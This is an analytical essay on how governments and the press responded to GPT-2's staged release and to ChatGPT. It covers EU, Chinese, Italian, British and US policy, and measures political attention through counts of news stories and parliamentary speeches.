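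OpenAI published a paper and a small version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. The company called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion. It also urged governments to monitor the progress and effects of AI more systematically.

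In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, so it may not have had a release schedule at the start.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Researchers could experiment without the risks of the full model |
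| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first version, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, and useful applications such as help with writing |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.

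Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews with researchers under pseudonyms, describes fear of misuse as only one of the motives for the staged release. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also described the decision as partly symbolic, because OpenAI wanted to change how laboratories published before much stronger models arrived. In January 2019, Google researchers listed the generation of long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system. Cameron recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." So OpenAI did want attention, though mainly from other researchers.

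OpenAI reported on misuse in August and again in November. For the full report, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019) watched websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. In nine months they saw no harm done by amateurs. Some users discussed how to misuse GPT-2, but none seemed able to do it. The researchers believed that press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They could not detect what states or skilled criminals were doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

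Outside partners showed that misuse was feasible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and two other movements. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

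By then the delay served little purpose, because others had released similar models. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-sized copy, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, had planned to publish a copy in June but changed his mind after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the habit of caution mattered more than this particular model. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed comparable models by about four to seven months.

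### Press coverage and the debate among researchers

Early headlines focused on the danger. BetaNews' *Fake news* reported that the system might be too dangerous to release and that people were calling it "deepfakes for text", after the AI-made videos that show people saying things they never said. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the decision to withhold the model drew more attention than the model's performance.

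Many researchers were annoyed. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demo while most academics had no access to the full model, and some critics called the announcement a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Others pointed out that GPT-2 used familiar methods and was only somewhat better than earlier models. Shevlane explains that the two complaints went together because a laboratory can hardly call its own work newly dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough.

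Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind Grover, a similar model for writing fake news, objected that withholding models from researchers was the greater danger, because nobody could then prepare defences. His team still withheld its largest version at first, partly to avoid annoying colleagues. Oren Etzioni, who ran one of the institutes behind Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

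Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open software, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same while arguing that people exaggerated the risk of fake news. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but published only the code. Cameron attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

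Specialists continued to recommend staged release for later models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that outside auditors test models during a staged release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) warns that leaks can undermine a staged release. When the company Stability AI tried to release its image generator in steps, someone leaked the full model after 12 days.

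In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former employee who had worked on the release, replied that "none of it" rested on that assumption, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. In Shevlane's interviews, staff talked about elections, disinformation and publishing habits, which suggests Brundage is right about the motives. The alarm was premature for GPT-2 itself, but others found staged release useful enough to adopt.

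### The hearing of June 2019

On 13 June 2019, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on manipulated media. The chairman, Adam Schiff, opened the hearing with several demonstrations, which he described in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (Schiff, 2019). Members heard a cloned voice, watched a face swap involving Senator Elizabeth Warren and tried to pick the real people out of four portraits, all of them synthetic. Schiff showed no machine-written text and did not name GPT-2, but one of his three scenarios for the 2020 election was a troll farm using text-generating algorithms to flood social media with false stories. This scenario is very close to OpenAI's warning in February and may be the clearest trace of GPT-2 in his statement.

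A video of the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, dominated the day. It had received millions of views on Facebook in 48 hours. Its maker had edited it crudely, without any AI. Both AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) and The Register (2019) focused on the clip.

In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark discussed GPT-2, explained staged release and asked for public money to study how other sciences handle dangerous findings. He thought large-scale regulation might become necessary, but for the time being he wanted the government to measure what AI could do, educate the public and fund research on detecting fakes. He had also asked people in the field for their views, and a common theme in the 25 replies was that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive.

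OpenAI could get a hearing in Congress without GPT-2. Ten months before the model was announced, OpenAI's Jack Clark spoke to a House subcommittee, and one of his three subjects was measuring and forecasting AI (Clark, 2018). Two weeks after the deepfakes hearing, he appeared before the House Science Committee. He illustrated recent progress with image recognition, speech recognition and games, including Go, and asked for the equivalent of a public weather service for AI (Clark, 2019).

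In July a group of senators introduced the Deepfake Report Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to study forged media, including text, sound and video. Congress later put a version of it into a defence act. GPT-2 may have influenced the mention of text, but the bill did not address how companies release models.

Congress was becoming more interested in AI. Mentions of AI in the congressional record more than tripled between the 2017–2018 and 2019–2020 Congresses, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report*. These two-year totals do not show how much of the increase was due to GPT-2 rather than other causes, such as competition with China.

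### Daniel Schiff's 63 documents

If GPT-2 affected federal agencies, it might appear in their strategy papers. Daniel Schiff started with the 66 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had collected on its AI website, and dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. He labelled paragraphs in the remaining 2,300 or so pages by the events, problems and solutions they mentioned. He weighted each document equally in his percentages so that the longest reports wouldn't dominate. He did all the labelling himself, so there is no check on whether another reader would have made the same choices.

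His definition of a focusing event was looser than Birkland's and did not require harm. He called five of his seven categories traditional: expert concerns, games, geopolitics and the military, adoption by industry and government, and technical advances. The other two were protests, and scandals and disasters. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, and only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Traditional events made up nearly 96 per cent of the total.

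The events therefore include capability demonstrations, which fall under games and technical advances. Schiff's typical example is from January 2019, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cited machines that outperform people at chess and Go as evidence of progress. This was almost three years after the match in Seoul.

GPT-2 does not appear among Schiff's examples. The risk of misinformation, OpenAI's main worry, came up fewer than 63 times, or less than once per document, so Schiff left it out of his ranking of problems. The ranking does include a broader category for misuse and hostile actors. This is only weak evidence that agencies ignored GPT-2, because many of the documents are older than the model and the collection leaves out congressional hearings. Officials also seldom referred to events of any kind. Schiff counted 274 mentions of events, compared with 4,689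 of problems.

### Why the political effect was small

One possible reason is that no harm followed. The June hearing fits this explanation, since a crude video with a real victim, whom every member of the committee knew, overshadowed a much more advanced system that had hurt nobody. But harm cannot be a general requirement, because AlphaGo hurt nobody, and neither had ChatGPT when politicians began to take an interest in it. Harm may matter more when a company presents its model as a danger, because people then wait to see whether the danger is real.

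A second possible explanation is that the public could not try the full model. For months most people saw only OpenAI's samples and journalists' accounts, so the announcement was more like an insider warning than a live televised match. But from May anyone could try the smaller versions on a website, TalkToTransformer, and from November the full model was public. No burst of hearings or bills followed. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to impress casual users.

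Later cases support this explanation only in part. ChatGPT was open to everyone and had a far greater effect, but it was also a much better product, so the comparison doesn't show how much access mattered. DeepSeek R1 was free to download for a week before most American politicians noticed it. The public could not play against AlphaGo in Seoul, yet anyone could see that it had won. In 2026 Claude Mythos got Washington's attention although Anthropic, three of whose founders co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, gave it only to selected organisations. Direct access seems to help, but GPT-2 lacked a result that a legislator could grasp without relying on the company's word.

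The third explanation, that no proposal was ready, is not quite true. Clark had been asking for better measurement since 2018, and OpenAI's own announcement mentioned that some people had proposed penalties for misusing deepfakes. But neither idea addressed whether a company should publish a powerful model and who should decide, which was the question GPT-2 raised. OpenAI took that question to other researchers. In March 2019 it helped organise a dinner on the subject with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for companies and academics, but the guests did not agree on whether laboratories should review their papers for possible misuse.

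The best support for this explanation is the comparison with South Korea in 2016 and the United States in 2025, where officials already had something to use. South Korea had existing research programmes, and the United States had the TikTok ban. The lack of a proposal explains why there was no bill on releasing models in 2019, but it explains less well why the chairman did not name GPT-2. That probably had more to do with the Pelosi video and with how little there was to show him of GPT-2.

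## ChatGPT and the laws of 2023

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, several governments were already writing rules for AI. The European Union (EU) had been working on an AI law for nineteen months. China had adopted a regulation on synthetic media five days earlier, and Britain and the United States had each published non-binding principles. No comparable efforts were under way when GPT-2 came out in 2019. Comparing these texts with what governments published in 2023 gives a fairly good idea of what ChatGPT changed, and the changes differed from place to place.

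### The EU: a wider law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter almost none. That approach relied on each system having an "intended purpose", but companies had for years been building systems without one, as *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out. The 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters' *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023).

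Specialists noticed the gap early. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, raised it in a public consultation in August 2021, according to its head of European policy (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). He has an interest in showing that his organisation was right, but documents from the time support him. Slovenia suggested treating general-purpose AI separately in November 2021, while it chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate. In May 2022 the member states discussed a French text on the subject (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*). By late 2022 the employers' federation BusinessEurope was complaining that broad rules for such systems went against the logic of the Act.

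The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved a compromise on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's launch. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the compromise contained a new title on general-purpose AI. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, so the adoption date alone could make those rules look like a response to ChatGPT.

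In February 2023, before the European Parliament had settled its position on the AI Act, one of its two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By 22 March, ChatGPT was complicating the talks, according to sources in Reuters' *AI vs EU* (2023). Over 11 days in April, a dozen members wrote duties for developers of foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, and other companies can adapt them to many tasks. Parliament adopted these duties on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

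| Text | Date | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | None; duties depend on a system's intended purpose |
| Council's position | December 2022 | Some of the duties for high-risk systems would apply, after the Commission had consulted and decided how |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Direct duties on developers of foundation models, whatever the use: reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, summarise copyrighted training data |
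| Final law | Agreed in December 2023 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary from nearly all developers; testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most capable models |

The launch therefore widened the Act, although work on general-purpose AI had already begun. It probably also slowed the law down. In November 2022 the Council expected Parliament's committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but they voted on 11 May. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. This is compatible with Uuk's account, since legislators can know about a gap in a law for a year and still be surprised when millions of voters start using a product that falls into it.

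The enthusiasm had faded by November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, partly to protect European start-ups. On 28 November Spain, then chairing the Council, offered a compromise that contained "only very limited obligations", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and left much of the detail to codes of practice. It reserved extra duties for models with systemic risk. A model could qualify if it was trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or had 10,000 business users in the EU. President Biden's executive order had used the same computing threshold four weeks earlier. The final EU law lowered the threshold to 10^25.

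### China: strict rules, then softer ones

China's Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, adopted rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes, on 25 November 2022. The rules also covered software that writes text or answers questions, so China had adopted rules for chatbots five days before ChatGPT was released. They took effect in January 2023 and required providers to label what their systems produced and, for deepfake services, to register users under their real names.

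The agency wrote another regulation anyway. On 11 April 2023, a month after the search company Baidu had opened its own chatbot to invited users, the agency published a draft on generative AI. The draft would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, in July, adopted many of the suggestions. The economic planning ministry signed it second, after the Cyberspace Administration, and in China the order of signatures indicates influence. The leadership also postponed a general AI law that officials had been discussing.

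ChatGPT probably prompted this regulation, although many of its mechanisms already existed. For example, the register on which companies had to list their systems came from a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. ChatGPT also shifted the focus from controlling information towards catching up with the United States. OpenAI did not offer the chatbot in China, so Chinese officials saw it mainly as a foreign rival's achievement, as they had AlphaGo.

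Singer and Sheehan attribute the softer line to this shock and to a bad economy. Growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and American controls on chip exports seemed to threaten the whole industry. The April draft doesn't fit this explanation well, because leaders who had already decided to put catching up first would probably not have let a regulator publish such a strict text more than four months after the launch. Perhaps the new priority took time to reach the censors. Or the lobbying may have mattered more than the shock, and the economy may have made officials more willing to listen.

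### Italy: a data leak

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT, but the block had little to do with the chatbot's capabilities. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. Italy's data protection authority opened its case on its own initiative after press reports of the bug, according to its final decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

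On 30 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, immediately offered to cooperate. DW reported that the authority was less concerned with AI itself than with breaches of data protection law. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the authority's privacy conditions for lifting the order, which required OpenAI to explain how it used people's data, keep out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent, and run a public information campaign. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, two days before the deadline.

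A data leak triggered Italy's block on ChatGPT, which the data protection authority imposed under a law in force since 2018. ChatGPT's launch mattered only because it had given OpenAI Italian users whose data could leak. The launch did not lead to a new Italian law or a new way of framing the issue, though European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April.

### Britain: from innovation to extinction

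The British government changed how it framed AI within about eight weeks. On 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch and two weeks after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, with no new law or regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

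The government's taskforce on foundation models also changed its focus. Ministers first promised it on 13 March, in a review of foreign and defence policy, to build up British capability in the field, and gave it £100 million in April. In June Sunak appointed the investor Ian Hogarth, who had recently published an essay warning of "God-like AI", to lead it. Under Hogarth it concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

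Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The dates support this finding. But Cheung treats the releases of late 2022 and early 2023, and the fears that followed them, as a single crisis, which makes it hard to isolate ChatGPT's effect. Officials knew about ChatGPT when they wrote the white paper and still proposed no new law, which suggests that ChatGPT alone would not have changed regulation much. The launch more plausibly led to the taskforce, which began as an effort to keep up with other countries.

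Cheung also thinks the new frame left out more ordinary harms. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung lists examples such as students cheating, a lawyer filing a brief with invented cases, and publishers replacing editors, and argues that governments should not sidestep these harms to focus on more dramatic dangers.

The same framing appeared in international initiatives. In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane counts the Bletchley summit among the first of these specifically on generative AI, along with the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of large economies and reports from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The officials behind the summit and the Hiroshima process presented "frontier AI" as a turning point for humanity, according to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*. At Bletchley, the EU and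 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of such models. China had published its own principles for global AI governance a few weeks earlier.

### The United States: six hearings and an executive order

Before ChatGPT, few members of Congress cared much about AI. Representative Jerry McNerney told Gulf News that when he took over the House AI caucus in 2018, a typical meeting drew 18 or 20 of the chamber's 435 members. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dined with legislators and showed them how ChatGPT could write a speech for them. By June, legislators were crowding into briefings, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said his office had met with nearly 100 outside experts.

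On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, at the first of six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

| Hearing | Witnesses then working for technology companies | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry |
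| Principles for regulation, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists |
| Legislating, September 2023 | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor |
| Journalism, January 2024 | None | The heads of a magazine publisher and two media associations; a journalism professor |
| Election deepfakes, April 2024 | The heads of three start-ups working on synthetic media | New Hampshire's secretary of state |
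| Insiders' perspectives, September 2024 | None | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris |

Of the 21 witnesses listed in Leach's paper, eight worked for technology companies at the time. Leach links another five to the industry, past or present, but they include some of its best-known critics, such as Marcus and Mitchell. The list does not support Leach's claim that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the industry, with ten of sixteen counted as its representatives. However, no witness spoke for a trade union, although senators and witnesses discussed the effects of AI on work.

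Leach is more convincing about the assumptions most people in the room shared. One was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among the technology's productive uses without that caveat. Russell, a critic of the companies, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

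Participants also assumed that nobody could stop the technology. In July Blumenthal told the subcommittee he did not think a pause in development would happen, although two of that day's three witnesses, Bengio and Russell, had signed a letter asking for one. Many participants treated American leadership in AI as a national interest that regulation must not endanger. Senator Chris Coons, for example, wanted AI that would strengthen open societies against the Chinese system.

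Leach believes that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up. But one of the paper's own examples suggests the opposite, since Senator Cory Booker said in May that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally of Nvidia used the same image in September. Senators may well have held these beliefs before any executive testified, but nobody can tell without comparing these hearings with earlier ones on AI. The hearings do show how narrow the debate was once ChatGPT had brought it to the Senate. The most ambitious proposal came from Altman, who asked for a federal agency to license powerful models. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law in September 2023, but Congress did not pass it.

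The president could act alone. Biden had secured voluntary promises on safety testing from seven companies in July, and on 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, it required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The White House's main statement on AI before ChatGPT's launch, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, had been a list of principles on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. The order kept those subjects and added biological weapons, cyberattacks and the most powerful models. ChatGPT, or the events that followed it, widened the scope of federal policy, shifted its emphasis towards security and probably sped the work up. But Donald Trump had signed orders on AI in 2019 and 2020, so some order under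 Biden was likely in any case.

### The rival triggers of spring 2023

Four other events drew the same officials' attention between March and May 2023, but some policy steps came too early to be responses to them.

| Event | Date in 2023 | Steps that came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March | Britain promises its taskforce |
| Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Dated 22 March, in the news a week later | The leak behind the Italian case; the first reports that ChatGPT was complicating the EU's talks |
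| Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | 1 May | China's draft regulation; Parliament's draft on foundation models; the £100 million for Britain's taskforce |
| Researchers and executives, Altman and Hinton among them, sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI | 30 May | The vote in Parliament's committees; Altman's Senate testimony; Sunak's meeting with the three companies |

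Nearly everything except the Bletchley summit began too early for the extinction statement to have prompted it. Preparations for the summit may also have begun before the statement, which appeared just as Sunak was preparing to discuss AI regulation with Biden (Wired-Gov, *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, 2023).

The pause letter is harder to dismiss as a cause. On 17 April the dozen members of the European Parliament negotiating the AI Act answered it in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They shared some of its concerns, rejected its "more alarmist statements" and promised rules for foundation models. But before mentioning the letter, they gave "widespread public access to powerful AI" as a reason to rethink their work. The same day, two of them proposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training data. This was unrelated to a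 pause and responded to a complaint from artists and publishers. The picture agency Getty Images was already suing over an image generator.

No government imposed a pause. If the letter had an effect, it was on how urgent the subject seemed and, in Britain, on how it was framed. In the European Parliament, talk of extinction met some irritation. Opening the debate on 13 June, Tudorache's fellow negotiator Brando Benifei remarked that the big technology companies often raised such alarms themselves, according to the Parliament's record, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).

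Subtracting these events would understate the effect of the launch, because the launch helped cause some of them. Newspapers gave the letter and Hinton's resignation so much space largely because their readers had spent the winter trying ChatGPT. But attributing the whole effect of those warnings to the launch would exaggerate its importance, since Hinton might have spoken out anyway. He said that the abilities of the newest models, including GPT-4, had alarmed him.

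OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it launched ChatGPT. Without that launch, the political response might have come only three and a half months later, when OpenAI released GPT-4, or sooner if a rival had released a chatbot first, as OpenAI reportedly feared.

Comparing countries cannot separate the effect of the launch from that of the warnings, because all of these governments experienced both in the same few weeks. The organisation behind the pause letter had also been asking for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, so the letter was not independent of the EU's work. In Kingdon's terms, the organisation was a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready, and ChatGPT gave it a far larger audience.

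### What remained by 2026

The bodies that governments founded in 2023 and 2024 have lasted better than some of the rules, as Downs's theory of the issue-attention cycle would predict. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and was still testing frontier models in 2026. In 2024 the Labour government promised a binding law on the most powerful models, but it had not appeared by the start of 2026.

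The testing institute that the Commerce Department founded alongside Biden's order outlasted the order under another name. Congress passed none of the licensing ideas from the Senate hearings.

China's generative AI measures are still in force. Under them, companies filed 64 services with the Cyberspace Administration in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Italy's block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, and the authority's case ended in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI appealed.

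The EU kept more of its rules than other governments did. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with them since August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The Act gives the Commission power to enforce these rules from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Uuk reports that nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the accompanying code of practice, which most large developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The new AI Office employed more than 125 people by July 2026.

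The duties still include the summary of training data that Parliament's negotiators proposed in April 2023, now broadened to cover all training content. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, the core of its 2021 text, by more than a year.

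## Counts of news, speeches and bills

Comparing legal texts from before and after ChatGPT can show which rules governments added in 2023, but measuring how much more attention journalists and politicians gave AI, and for how long, requires counts of news stories, speeches and bills. The main difficulty is that many of these counts were already rising before the launch. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that mentions of AI and machine learning were still increasing in the US Congress and the British Parliament in 2020, although they fell in Canada's. A simple comparison of the months before and after the launch may therefore attribute to ChatGPT growth that would have happened without it.

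### Separating a jump from a trend

An interrupted time series is a regression that deals with this problem. A researcher counts something at regular intervals, such as mentions of AI each month, and fits this equation:

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

Y is the count in month t, and T is the month of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from month T onwards. The number b0 is the starting level, and b1 is the monthly growth before the event. The number b2 is the immediate jump relative to the old trend, and b3 is the change in monthly growth afterwards. The error term is the variation that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

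In an invented example, newspapers mention AI 100 times in one month, and the count rises by 10 each month to reach 150 in the sixth. Then a company launches a product, and over the next six months the count rises steadily from 300 to 400. The average is 125 before the launch and 350 after it, which is 2.8 times as high. But on the old trend the count would have risen from 160 to 210 in those six months, averaging 185, and 350 is only 1.9 times that. If the first month is month 0, the regression gives b0 = 100, b1 = 10, b2 = 140 (300 mentions minus the 160 expected on the old trend) and b3 = 10 (growth of 20 a month minus the earlier 10).

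Even the ratio of 1.9 assumes that growth would have continued in a straight line. Going from 100 to 150 in five monthly steps is also growth of about 8 per cent a month, and at that rate the average would have been 201 and the ratio 1.7. Six months of data is too little to distinguish a straight line from a curve, so researchers need a long series from before the event.

Mentions in one month tend to resemble those of the month before, and a plain regression that ignores this makes its estimates look more certain than they are. Counts also fall when parliaments break for Christmas and elections. The regression's estimate of an event's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same month. One check is to run the regression on a series that the event should not have affected, such as bills on unrelated subjects. Another is to run it at dates without such an event, to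 see how often jumps of the same size appear.

### News and tweets

News coverage shows the clearest jump. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose 6.4-fold, from 132 articles to 842. In their abstract they give the increase as tenfold, which these averages do not support. They compared the two six-month periods without fitting a trend, and they did not claim that the launch caused the difference.

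Only a very steep earlier trend could explain the increase. Image generators such as DALL·E 2 were already attracting coverage in the summer of 2022. If the number of articles had doubled in the six months before the launch, linear growth would have produced about 238 articles a month over the following six months, and compound growth about 303. The actual figure is 3.5 times the first estimate and 2.8 times the second. There may also have been no upward trend, since Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of leading English-language outlets in which coverage of AI had been declining since 2018.

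The jump may be inflated because the articles came from Google searches, apparently run in mid-2023, and Google may favour recent pages. About 1 per cent of the Fox News articles date from before the launch. Fox may have rarely covered AI until then, or the search may have missed its older stories.

Coverage of AI that did not mention ChatGPT also grew. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned the chatbot, which leaves very roughly 200 to 400 a month that did not, compared with 132 a month in the earlier period. The share of articles with language about danger, such as warnings or risks, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two coders then read 200 sentences of this kind from each period and noted whether AI was the source of the danger. One found that the share in which it was rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5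 per cent. The later period includes the warnings of spring 2023, such as the pause letter, which may have contributed more to the darker tone than the launch did.

Attention on Twitter fell and recovered within two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that about a fifth of the users in their data joined the ChatGPT discussion in its first 12 days. The number of tweets dropped from the middle of December until the new year, then rose again in January after news of Microsoft's interest in investing in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT. Neither announcement demonstrated a new capability. Counts that ended at Christmas would have suggested a short-lived craze, although the holiday probably caused part of the dip.

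The tweets also became more critical because the sceptics joined late, and early enthusiasts seldom changed their minds. A count that covers tone as well as volume can therefore shift when the speakers change, even if no individual changes their mind.

### Speeches in parliament

News coverage can rise without politicians paying attention, so speeches are a more direct measure of political attention. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly, combining software analysis of the transcripts with close reading of some of the material. Talk of AI surged in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Members of Congress stressed defence, Singaporean members stressed innovation and the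 workforce, and members of the European Parliament stressed ethical governance. Swiss members said little about AI and concentrated on regulation.

A surge in four legislatures at once is unlikely to have a purely domestic cause, such as one country's election, but the warnings of spring 2023 remain a possible cause. The study's main advantage is its nearly nine years of earlier data, enough for an interrupted time series to estimate the prior trend properly.

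Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, the German internet research centre where Goldmann works, reports that the narratives in these documents hardly changed, even after the launch of ChatGPT. This is compatible with the surge that Suter and colleagues found, because members were already discussing the AI Act in terms of ethics and regulation before the launch and apparently went on to do so more often.

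The number of speeches mentioning AI can also jump without any capability demonstration. Students and researchers at a Helsinki workshop found 1,025 speeches that mentioned AI in British parliamentary debates, more than 250 of them in 2018. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* attributes the spike to a government debate that year on a report from a parliamentary committee on AI, and to politicians who had begun to use the term as a catchphrase, often in a list with other fashionable technologies. A regression with its event date set to April 2018 would show a large jump, much of it from passing mentions.

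Passing mentions are common elsewhere too. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles containing the term. They read the articles and judged that 74, fewer than a quarter, were really about AI.

The largest count of speeches begins too late to measure the effect of the launch. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, gathered 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that touched on AI was 1.06 per cent in 2023 and 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026. Because these are shares of all speeches, they do not rise merely because a parliament sits longer or its members talk more. The search terms were deliberately broad and included automation and related technologies. Chueri and Törnberg removed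 false matches only from the speeches about AI and work, their main subject, so both percentages are probably somewhat too high.

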